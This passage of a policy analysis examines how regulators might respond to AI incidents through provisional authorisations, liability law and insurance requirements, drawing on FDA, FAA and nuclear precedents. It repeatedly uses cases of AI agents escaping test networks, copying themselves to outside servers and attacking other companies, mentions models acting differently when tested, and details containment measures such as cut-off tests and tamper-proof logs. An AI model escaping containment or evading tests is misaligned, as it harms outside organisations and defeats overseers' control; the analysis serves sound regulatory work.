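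The full investigation in 2023 was no better at preventing a failure on the next flight than the quicker decisions in 2025, and neither route did so reliably. The public was protected on Flight 9 by a condition set in case the repair failed. For the hypothetical agent, a physically separate network could limit the harm from a failure, as the empty ocean did for Flight 9. An AI regulator should therefore ask first what would happen if the repair failed, and only then how likely that is.

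### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a clinical hold on a trial of an experimental drug. A partial hold stops only some of the work. For example, the FDA might bar new patients or high doses while letting current patients continue on a low dose. Once the company has answered every concern, the FDA has 30 days to reply, but the company cannot resume the suspended work until the FDA agrees.

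A company may start a first trial 30 days after filing its application unless the FDA objects, but after a problem it needs the FDA's explicit approval to proceed. The same approach makes sense for AI, because a serious incident is a reason to doubt the developer's judgement of what is safe.

The European Union also grants conditional approval to some medicines that meet an urgent need before the full evidence is available. The approval lasts one year, can be renewed, and requires the company to carry out further studies. This suits a treatment for a fatal disease, where delay also causes deaths. A developer that wants to resume cyber tests will rarely have as strong a case for going ahead on incomplete evidence.

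### What should happen at expiry?

The OpenAI proposal takes the opposite approach to the FDA's rule on holds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would have to finish its evaluation within a period set by law. If CAISI missed the deadline, even because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan objects that this rule constrains developers least when CAISI is overloaded. Suppose CAISI can test six models in a quarter and developers submit ten. Developers could then release four without a completed test, and a developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to answer CAISI's questions slowly. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

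OpenAI's rule protects developers from a regulator that blocks a model by never deciding, and Khan accepts the value of not letting a single government censor control releases. But a deadline can work without granting permission automatically when the regulator misses it. The FAA has 180 days to decide on a new launch licence and took an average of 93 over a two-year period, even though its space office's policy is to finish its safety evaluation before issuing a decision.

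OpenAI's proposal concerns new models, not models involved in an incident. After an incident, a regulator could choose between three defaults.

| If the regulator misses the date | Who gains from delay | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may resume everything | The developer | It relies on a repair that nobody has checked |
| The narrow permission continues for a short, fixed time | Neither side gains much | Officials keep extending it |
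| All the work stops | A regulator that wants to avoid a decision | A developer that did everything right pays for a staff shortage |

The second default is fairest if the developer submitted complete evidence on time. If the developer did not, the work should stop. The permission should not widen in either case just because the date has passed.

### A sample authorisation

For the agent that escaped over a weekend, an authorisation might look like this. All the figures are illustrative.

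| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Before the first run | An outsider who has the network plans spends five days looking for a route to the internet and finds none |
| Permitted | Cyber tests of the model involved, on a physically separate network |
| Not permitted | Tests with internet access, tests by contractors, publication of the model's weights |
| Not affected | Customers' use of the developer's other models |
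| Duration | 90 days |
| Monitoring | Staff on duty whenever an agent is running, including weekends; logs stored where the agent cannot alter them |
| Reporting | Any contact with an outside address, within 24 hours |
| Test by day 45 | 30 trials of the automatic cut-off |
| Wider permission | If the cut-off works every time, the agent may reach 20 approved addresses through a monitored gateway |
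| Narrower permission | If the agent reaches any other address, all the tests stop until an outsider has found the cause |
| Expiry | The developer submits its evidence by day 75, or the permission ends on day 90 |
| Late decision | If the evidence was complete and on time, the current permission continues for 14 days, then ends |

In each trial of the cut-off, the outsider secretly opens a connection to a decoy server and checks whether the cut-off disconnects the agent within a minute. A cut-off that failed one time in ten would pass all 30 trials only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Even 30 passes would be limited evidence, because the outsider can test only the kinds of connection they think of.

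The regulator could also require a bond to make sure the developer pays for the tests and finishes the repairs. The authorisation should list the changes that need new approval. California's rules for driverless vehicles are a useful model because a company must apply again before it adds a new type of road, a new area or a new vehicle, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For an AI agent, the equivalents would be a new tool, wider network access or a more capable version of the model.

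### What is harder for AI

Before the 2026 rules, the DMV knew of immobilised driverless cars only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. An AI agent running inside a company would be harder to monitor, because the public cannot see it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that government examiners inspect internal use as well as public releases. It would also require developers to report quarterly on how far they have automated their own research, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work. These reports would help a regulator notice that a developer was using a restricted model for more than its authorisation allowed, but they would come too late to stop a breach that lasted a weekend.

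An end date on a provisional authorisation is useless for published weights because the developer cannot recall them. Khan adds that, after publication, the developer can no longer observe incidents, so it could not supply the evidence that the authorisation depends on. A regulator should therefore treat publication as permanent and exclude it from any provisional authorisation.

Tests may not predict how a model will behave either. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, and a model may act differently if it can tell it is being tested. This is another reason to prefer conditions that limit damage, since running an agent on a separate network protects outsiders whether or not anyone understands the agent. This does not help much with a model that millions of people already use, so the regulator would have to rely on limits such as fewer users or fewer tools.

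Provisional authorisation takes skilled staff. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the main difficulties to be hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and the cost of secure computers for classified work. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to assess them itself instead of first building up a private industry of assessors. A regulator with two qualified engineers could supervise one authorisation like the sample. But if five developers had incidents in the same summer, as could easily have happened in 2026, that regulator would have to suspend some tests because it could not supervise them all.

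### Conditions that never end, or never matter

Temporary conditions can become permanent because an official risks blame for lifting a restriction too early but seldom for keeping it too long. A limit on renewals would help. After two, for example, the regulator could be required to either restore full permission or begin formal proceedings to suspend the activity, and to publish its reasons. This might force a decision while the evidence is still unclear, but the developer could then appeal it. Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes that its whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it, which guards against outdated rules but is far too slow to help a developer stuck under one restriction.

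The opposite danger is that the conditions become a formality. In 2011, the FDA provisionally approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but patients continued to take the drug until the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023. An automatic end date would have shifted the burden of proof from the FDA to the company, which would have had to justify continued sales.

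A regulator can approve changes quickly without treating the review as a formality. SpaceX submitted its report on Flight 8 on 14 May 2025, and a day later the FAA approved changes to the company's licence and raised the permitted number of launches from five a year to 25, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA clears SpaceX to launch its 9th Starship super heavy rocket*. But the FAA withheld permission for the next launch for about another week. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's long-term test programme while holding back the next test until an outsider had checked the network.

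A developer might also cite its authorisation in court as proof that it had been careful. The law should rule this out, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for the results of government examinations. Otherwise the software company could find it harder to recover its losses from a second escape than from the first.

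## Can an insurance requirement make a developer safer?

An insurer that would have to pay for an agent's next escape has a financial reason to prevent it. It can try to do so in several ways, each of which can fail.

| What the insurer does | How it might prevent another escape | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prices by risk | Charges less if the test network is physically separate | It cannot tell whether the network really is separate |
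| Sets conditions | Covers tests only if staff are on duty whenever an agent is running | Nobody knows which conditions work |
| Inspects | Sends an engineer to look for open connections | Rival insurers win customers by asking fewer questions |
| Excludes some losses | Leaves the developer to pay for accidents in tests with internet access | A developer that cannot pay ignores the exclusion, and victims get nothing |
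| Advises after a loss | Passes on lessons from other developers' incidents | Its lawyers tell the developer to write less down |
| Refuses cover | Stops the tests, if the law makes cover compulsory | It may refuse every AI company, careful or not |

Insurance also creates moral hazard, because the developer has less to lose. Suppose weekend staff cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million claim from 10 to 5 per cent. An uninsured developer that could pay the claim would hire them, because they would save it an average of 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million a year. If a policy covered the whole claim for a fixed premium, the developer would save nothing by hiring them, so it would not. A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays itself, would restore the incentive only if it came to at least $40 million. An insurer that could check the staff rota would do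 better to offer a discount of up to $5 million or make weekend staff a condition of cover.

### When the benefit can outweigh the moral hazard

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes two questions for predicting which effect will be larger. The first is how distorted a company's incentives are without insurance, because an insurer cannot improve on a company that already takes the right amount of care. The second is whether insurers in that market are likely to correct the distortions.

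Frontier developers have several distorted incentives besides being judgment-proof:

- They are racing for market share, and safety research costs a lot up front while rivals can copy the results.
- A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, but each bears only part of that cost.
- They may expect the government to rescue them or pay the victims.
- The developer willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Frequent small accidents would soon correct its view, but rare disasters come too late to do so.

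Trout expects insurance to help least when a product harms its own buyers, since they can switch to a competitor. Outsiders, such as the software company in the invented case, lack that leverage. Insurance is therefore most promising for rare losses above about $100 million that fall on outsiders. One of Trout's examples, written before the attack on Hugging Face, is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

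Whether insurers will make the effort depends on the market. They do more for a few large customers than for many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialised insurers tend to prevent more losses than general ones, as do mutuals, which their customers own. Competition can discourage prevention, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may then lose that customer to a cheaper rival. A single insurer avoids this problem, but it might prefer low standards if courts judge developers by the usual practice in the industry, because better practice at one developer would make the others it covers easier to sue. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

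The studies that Trout collects fit this pattern fairly well. Insurance seems to have reduced large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it did little to reduce small, frequent pollution and sometimes made it worse. In an American study of car insurance, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer, though safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly taught them how to avoid lawsuits.

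Trout finds that insurance has a large potential benefit for frontier AI, but that the market will not deliver it by itself. Trout compares two kinds of mandate. A broad mandate would make many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover against ordinary harms. Insurers would probably compete on price, exclude disasters and learn about the risks only after claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge it.

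A narrow mandate would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to insure against named catastrophes, with coverage limits of $2 billion or more and no use of captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover). An insurer with that much at stake would have to study how such accidents happen rather than wait for claims. The next section examines the difficulty of finding anyone to sell the policy. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but operates in the market that a mandate would enlarge.

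### Nuclear power and cyber insurance as precedents

Supporters of regulation by insurance point to nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on compulsory cover for harm to outsiders, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants. It adjusts each plant's premium based on a score from those inspections. According to an earlier paper by Trout, the insurer also shares its reports and recommendations with the plants.

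Operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that insurers increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk overall, not just by whether they comply with the rules.

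This is good evidence that insurers can inspect seriously, but weaker evidence that their inspections prevent accidents. Every American nuclear plant has compulsory insurance and a federal regulator, so there is no uninsured group for comparison. The institute's warning worked partly because the regulator could act on it. At Davis-Besse, the plant's own workers, not an insurer's engineer, found the hole in the top of the reactor vessel.

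The main counterexample is cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers tried for more than two decades to reduce cyber risk and largely failed, for reasons that apply to AI at least as much:

- Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old data misleading.
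- Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed how a company had actually set up its defences. More intrusive checks would have driven customers to competitors.
- Premiums mostly followed a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little discount.
- Insurers lacked good evidence on which defences worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept that information out of the record, in case it helped someone sue.

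Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that AI insurers would probably help developers limit their liability without making their systems much safer. They prefer laws that require companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers the data they need.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk fairly well overall. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet claims and related costs that year came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums, below the 40 to 60 per cent insurers usually aim for. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and Trout attributes this to the pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the unexpected wave of ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, after which insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. The pandemic can't explain all of those claims, because the wave began before it.

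The figures on claims also do not answer the main objection. They show that insurers made money, but an insurer can do that by raising premiums after a bad year and excluding the worst losses, even if its customers suffer as many attacks as before. Trout accepts that the figures are little evidence of how accurately insurers priced individual customers. The reply is that even a crude premium, based on the size of a developer's operations, would make it deploy risky systems less widely. That may be true of products, but the agents of 2026 escaped from tests, and a premium based on revenue would be the same however many such tests the developer ran.

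The table compares the two precedents with frontier AI. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Few and large | Many, of all sizes | Few and large |
| Speed of technical change | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Deliberate attackers | Rarely | Nearly always | Sometimes |
| Knowledge of the risk | Few accidents, but good engineering models | Patchy claims data | Little of either |
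| Agreed precautions | Many | Some | Few |
| Liability to outsiders | Strict, and on the operator alone | Often unclear | Mostly untested |

Insuring frontier AI developers would resemble insuring nuclear plants in that there are few customers, so an insurer could afford to inspect each one thoroughly. In most other respects it would be closer to cyber insurance, and the inspector might not know what to look for. How much this matters depends on the incident. An engineer can check whether a test network is connected to the internet and whether an agent can alter its own logs, but cannot yet certify that a model will not try to escape. An insurance requirement is therefore more likely to improve the security of tests than the behaviour of models.

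### Why insurance needs liability behind it

Liability insurance pays only what the customer legally owes. A company that expects never to owe anything therefore has no reason to buy it, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy paper. Requiring the company to buy insurance would not solve the problem, because the premium would no longer reflect the harm.

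Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If victims could recover all of it, an insurer would expect to pay $10 million a year. If gaps in the law let them recover only a fifth, the insurer would expect to pay $2 million. A $3 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $5 million of harm a year on average, but in that second case it would save the insurer only $1 million. The insurer could offer no larger discount, so the developer would not take the precaution.

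Weil and Arnold also warn against safe harbours that remove liability in return for light duties such as publishing safety information. They consider these duties a useful addition to liability but a poor replacement for it.

#### Bills that would widen liability

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has written two model bills. Neither has legal force until a legislature adopts it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

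The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no such threshold. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, who would owe damages if a defect caused harm. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider how well people could control it, how the developer secured it, and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release. Following regulations would not by itself be a defence. Developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The record-keeping rule would discourage the kind of silence that Schwarcz and Wolff found among cyber insurers' lawyers.

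The $400,000 outage in the invented case is far too small to fall under the catastrophe bill. The software company might have a claim under the product bill, but the developer could argue that an open connection is a defect in its network, not its model. Product liability law also often excludes purely financial losses, such as a day of missed bookings.

Even under strict liability, a developer can't pay more than it owns, so strict liability works better with compulsory insurance, which the product bill does not include. Liability under the catastrophe bill might be hard to insure, because victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer that helped make the model, and an insurer could end up paying for another company's mistake. Trout's earlier paper also recommends strict liability, but would hold only one developer liable and cap its liability well above what it could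 pay.

#### The Illinois bill that would have narrowed it

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would instead exempt a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

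A developer whose agent carelessly caused $900 million of damage in a cyberattack could still have owed all of it, but might have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1.1 billion. Insurers would have had no reason to charge for the catastrophes that Trout most wants developers to insure against, or to inspect developers to help prevent them.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. On 22 May, its last committee deadline, the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it remained in mid-June.

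Illinois passed SB 315 instead, with the support of both companies. It requires large developers to hire outside auditors, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million. Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026) reports that lawmakers added a clause saying the bill gives private citizens no new right to sue. The governor signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, though Schweikert had reported that lawmakers moved the date to 2028. The audits could help an insurer judge a developer, but the law leaves victims' legal claims largely unchanged.

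PPC Land reported in April that bills in New York and Rhode Island would increase developers' liability. It also quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called compulsory insurance "a decent step" because insurers would then have to work out what the risks realistically are.

### Buying cover after an incident

Most proposals would make developers buy insurance before any incident occurs. Under a graduated system, the regulator might require it only after an incident, which would change how the requirement works in several ways.

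The insurer would know more because it could read the logs, the repair plan and any audit before setting a price. It would also have more leverage than a cyber insurer that fears losing a customer, because the developer could not resume its tests without a policy. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, an insurer could have refused to cover further tests until its own engineers had examined OpenAI's safeguards, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess.

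The price would also jump. Suppose four developers each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $100 million claim, and a fifth, which has had an incident, has a 10 per cent chance. If all five had to buy cover and the insurer could not tell them apart, each would pay $2.8 million a year, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. If only the fifth had to buy cover, it would pay $10 million. The higher price is fairer because it reflects the developer's own risk, but it makes reporting an incident more expensive. If a concealed incident had a one-in-five chance of discovery, the extra $7.2 million would add $28.8 million to the penalty needed to deter concealment.

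Insurers might refuse to cover a developer in poor condition at any price. If they refused because its fixes were bad, the refusal would be useful evidence. But they might refuse because they avoid AI altogether, and then the requirement would become a ban that no official had decided to impose. The regulator should ask insurers for their reasons and decide for itself whether to suspend the tests. It should also accept other proof that the developer can pay, or the rule will mostly hurt small companies.

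A new policy would not help the victims of the incident that prompted it, because insurers do not cover losses that have already happened. It might not cover later harm from the same incident either. If the agent had left a copy of itself on an outside server in March, and the copy had caused damage in June, a policy bought in April might have paid nothing because the escape happened before the policy began. A regulator that requires insurance should therefore require it to cover later harm from earlier escapes, or require a separate bond for that risk.

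It would be better to require every frontier developer to carry modest cover in advance, and to raise the amount after an incident. The insurer would then already know the developer and could inspect it before the first escape. The regulator would also have to write some duties into the policy, the most important being that the insurer and its lawyers must not restrict what the developer tells the authorities.

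### How much cover?

American law on rocket launches provides one way to set the amount of insurance. The FAA estimates the "maximum probable loss" from each licensed launch, and the company must buy insurance for that sum or show that it can pay in some other way. For harm to outsiders, the estimate includes any loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance. The law caps the requirement at $500 million, or at the most cover available at a reasonable price if that is less. SpaceX had to carry the legal maximum of $500 million for Starship's ninth flight.

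An AI regulator could do the same for a set of tests:

1. Define the activity, such as 90 days of cyber tests on a particular network.
2. Estimate the chance that it will cause outsiders a loss of a given size.
3. Choose how unlikely a loss must be before the developer may leave it uninsured.
4. Require cover for the largest loss that is at least that likely.
5. Recalculate when the network, the model or its tools change.

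The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Loss to outsiders of at least | Chance if the network has internet access | Chance if the network is physically separate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |
| $100 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 million |

If the regulator set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the developer would need $1 billion of cover for tests with internet access but only $100 million for tests on a separate network. Trout's contacts with insurers suggest that smaller policies cost 6 to 10 per cent of their limit each year. At 6 per cent, the developer would save $54 million a year by using the separate network, so the rule would reward a safer design even if the insurer never inspected anything.

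The amount of cover required depends heavily on the threshold. Insurers often plan for a loss that has a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded in a year. That threshold would require only $1 million of cover for the tests with internet access, while the launch rule's threshold of 1 in 10 million would require at least $10 billion for either network, unless the law capped the amount.

The FAA can estimate where debris will fall and how many people live there, but nobody can defend a figure such as 1 in 5,000 for an escaped agent. A regulator could instead limit what the agent can reach and add up the possible damage. For example, if the 20 approved addresses in the sample authorisation belonged to 20 organisations and none could lose more than $5 million, $100 million of cover would be enough. Losses could exceed that amount if the agent got around the monitored gateway, so the regulator should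 have an outsider try to break the gateway before accepting the policy.

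## Is there enough insurance for AI developers to buy?

In late 2026, a frontier developer that needed $100 million of insurance could probably have found it. It would have struggled to find $1 billion, and no insurer offered enough for a catastrophe. Businesses that use AI face a separate shortage of cover for mistakes they make with someone else's model. Most published policies and statistics concern these businesses rather than the developers.

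### What developers carry

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted conflicting figures in that report. OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, paying claims from the roughly $60 billion it had from investors. Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

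The largest developers also hold ordinary corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. But they cannot buy enough cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said they were willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer of Marsh, the largest insurance broker, said there was too little capacity for every part of the risk, though he thought this was changing. Both men benefit if customers believe that AI cover is scarce and valuable.

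Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its registration statement, which an American company must file before selling shares to the public. The statement came out on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities (unlimited promises to cover other parties' losses) and said that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement.

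The warning matches what insurers and brokers say about the market, but it does not prove that Anthropic asked for a very large policy and failed to get one. Companies that go public routinely list many risks, an expert on share offerings told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), and leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit.

### Specialist policies

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, describes most of the specialist products in the table. The last row comes from aicentral's *The coverage gap*. A dash means these sources give no limit.

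| Insurer | Main buyers | What it covers | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Companies that build or run a model | A model that misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | AI companies, such as ElevenLabs | Losses from AI systems | $50 million |
| Armilla | Businesses that use AI | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulations | $25 million |
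| Testudo | Medium and large businesses that use generative AI | Lawsuits over that use | — |
| AXA XL | Companies that build or run their own generative models | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | — |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Small and medium businesses | Injury, property damage, advertising claims | — |

A developer might buy one of these policies and still have no cover for an agent's escape. Munich Re's policy pays when a model performs worse than agreed, but an agent that breaks into an outside company during a hacking test may still meet the agreed level of performance. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which arguably include every frontier model. A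 regulator that requires insurance for cyber tests would therefore have to check both whether the policy covers those tests and how much it would pay.

### What the exclusions show

While specialist insurers add AI cover, many general insurers are preparing to remove it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. National Law Review describes three for general liability policies:

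- CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only advertising and personal injury claims, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work.

The phrase "arise from" is broad. Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that an insurer might refuse a contractor's later claim on a project if the contractor used AI for a single estimate on it.

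Rosanes is also the best available source for a widely quoted count of these exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 as exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies, but Rosanes reports that the records cover several kinds of policy and that the number filed was much higher.

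A filing does not mean that any customer has lost cover, because the insurer may never use the form. AIG, for example, told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states also probably accounts for 40 records. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout so far limited. Marsh has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions, which may slow the use of exclusions.

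The count is even weaker evidence about frontier developers. Trades Coverage looked mainly at standard policies that builders and shops buy, whereas a large developer's broker can negotiate special wording. OpenAI could keep its $300 million of cover even if all contractors lost theirs. An exclusion directly affects a developer if an insurer adds it to the developer's own policy. The insurer Berkley has written an exclusion broad enough to apply to both the development and use of AI, according to another article in National Law Review.

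Exclusions could also affect developers indirectly. If the software company in the invented case had cyber insurance, its insurer might pay the $400,000 and then try to recover it from the developer. If the policy excluded AI, the company would have to pursue the developer itself. But an insurer that has excluded AI from thousands of ordinary policies has less to lose if a popular model fails, so it might be more willing to insure the model's developer.

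### Why capacity is small

CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI in 2025 against nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. AI failed three, raised problems on five and passed one. The failed tests included those on the size of the largest possible loss and on how much insurers know about their customers' use of AI.

#### Little history and fast change

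Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI losses have varied enormously. Air Canada had to pay C$812 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Nobody can calculate a useful average from such cases, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate the cost of one.

Data also loses its value quickly. CSIS cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A developer may also release several new models during a one-year policy, which must either leave the later models uncovered or commit the insurer to covering models it has never seen.

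#### Hidden information

A developer knows far more about its models and tests than its insurer does. Developers also keep some of their most dangerous models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Gallagher Re concluded that restricted access and outdated benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Insurers also know little about businesses that use AI. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers often could not tell whether a customer used AI.

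#### Unclear law

An insurer also has to guess what courts will make a developer pay. In the United States, a 1996 law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may protect AI companies less because their models help create the content. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability.

Contracts reduce the uncertainty about how much a developer could owe its paying customers. OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months. But an outsider such as the software company has never signed such a contract, so the limit does not apply to it. Insurers therefore know least about a developer's liability to outsiders, which is what a regulator would most want them to cover.

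#### Many claims at once

According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He said they could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims at the same time.

Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 per cent yearly chance of claiming the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and fewer than one year in a hundred will bring more than 125 claims. Now suppose all the businesses use the same model and claim only if it fails, which happens once a century. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer has to pay $10 billion at once. If keeping that much money available costs 5 per cent a year, the insurer spends $500 million a year on it, five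 times the average cost of claims.

A fault in an OpenAI model could lead to claims against OpenAI and against thousands of businesses that use the model, and the same insurer may have sold policies to both. This may help explain why OpenAI's reported cover was lower than the loss Kalinich thought insurers could bear.

A cyber test is a better risk in this respect. An agent that escapes may break into only a few organisations, and the damage does not depend on how many customers the developer has. Insurers might therefore be more willing to cover a developer's tests on a separate network than the worldwide use of its model. The exception is an agent that copies itself widely or attacks software that many companies share.

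CSIS considers hidden information the most fundamental problem and argues that the others become easier to fix once insurers can verify what their customers do. This is right for ordinary losses. But even if the insurer in the example knew exactly how likely the model was to fail, it would still have to pay out $10 billion if the model failed. Better information would let it set the right price, but that price might be more than its customers would pay.

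### Ordinary, severe and catastrophic losses

How much the shortage matters depends on the size of the loss. Bloomberg Law argues that most harmful AI events could be severe but not catastrophic, and that companies may be able to insure against many of them. The boundaries in the table are rough.

| Loss | Example | Cover for a developer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: up to $50 million | The $400,000 outage | One policy is enough, if its wording fits |
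| Severe: $50 million to several billion dollars | An agent disables a payment network for days | Perhaps a few hundred million dollars, from several insurers |
| Catastrophic: tens of billions of dollars or more | A long failure of a power grid, or a pandemic | Very little compared with the loss |

For a large risk, a broker usually combines policies in layers. If each policy covers $50 million, for example, the first insurer pays the first $50 million of a loss and the second pays the next $50 million. Covering a $1 billion loss would take 20 such policies, and the narrow mandate that Trout prefers, with limits of $2 billion or more, would take at least 40 for each developer. The three limits in the earlier table add up to only $125 million, and those policies cover different kinds of loss, so a broker could not simply stack them. Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting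 Company also all have links to the same insurance market, Lloyd's of London, so a single disaster could hit several of the layers.

The insurance industry has the money for layers of this size. CSIS notes that a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for its property or for cargo at sea. Insurers are choosing not to offer that much cover for AI liability, and they could change their minds.

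An insurer might not pay even if the policy is large enough. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences for the AI community, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. Two $50 million policies would match that sum, but a liability insurer might have owed nothing because no court had ordered OpenAI to pay Hugging Face.

### When a duty to insure becomes a ban

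An insurance requirement amounts to a ban if the law demands more coverage than anyone sells and accepts no other proof that a developer can pay. CSIS gives an example from shipping. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports plummeted even though nobody had blocked the ships.

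Those governments meant to stop the trade, but an AI regulator that demanded $1 billion of cover for cyber tests might stop the tests by accident, without issuing written findings, setting an end date or allowing an appeal. The table shows the likely effect of different requirements.

| Cover required | If only outside insurance counts | If developers may rely on their own money |
|---|---|---|
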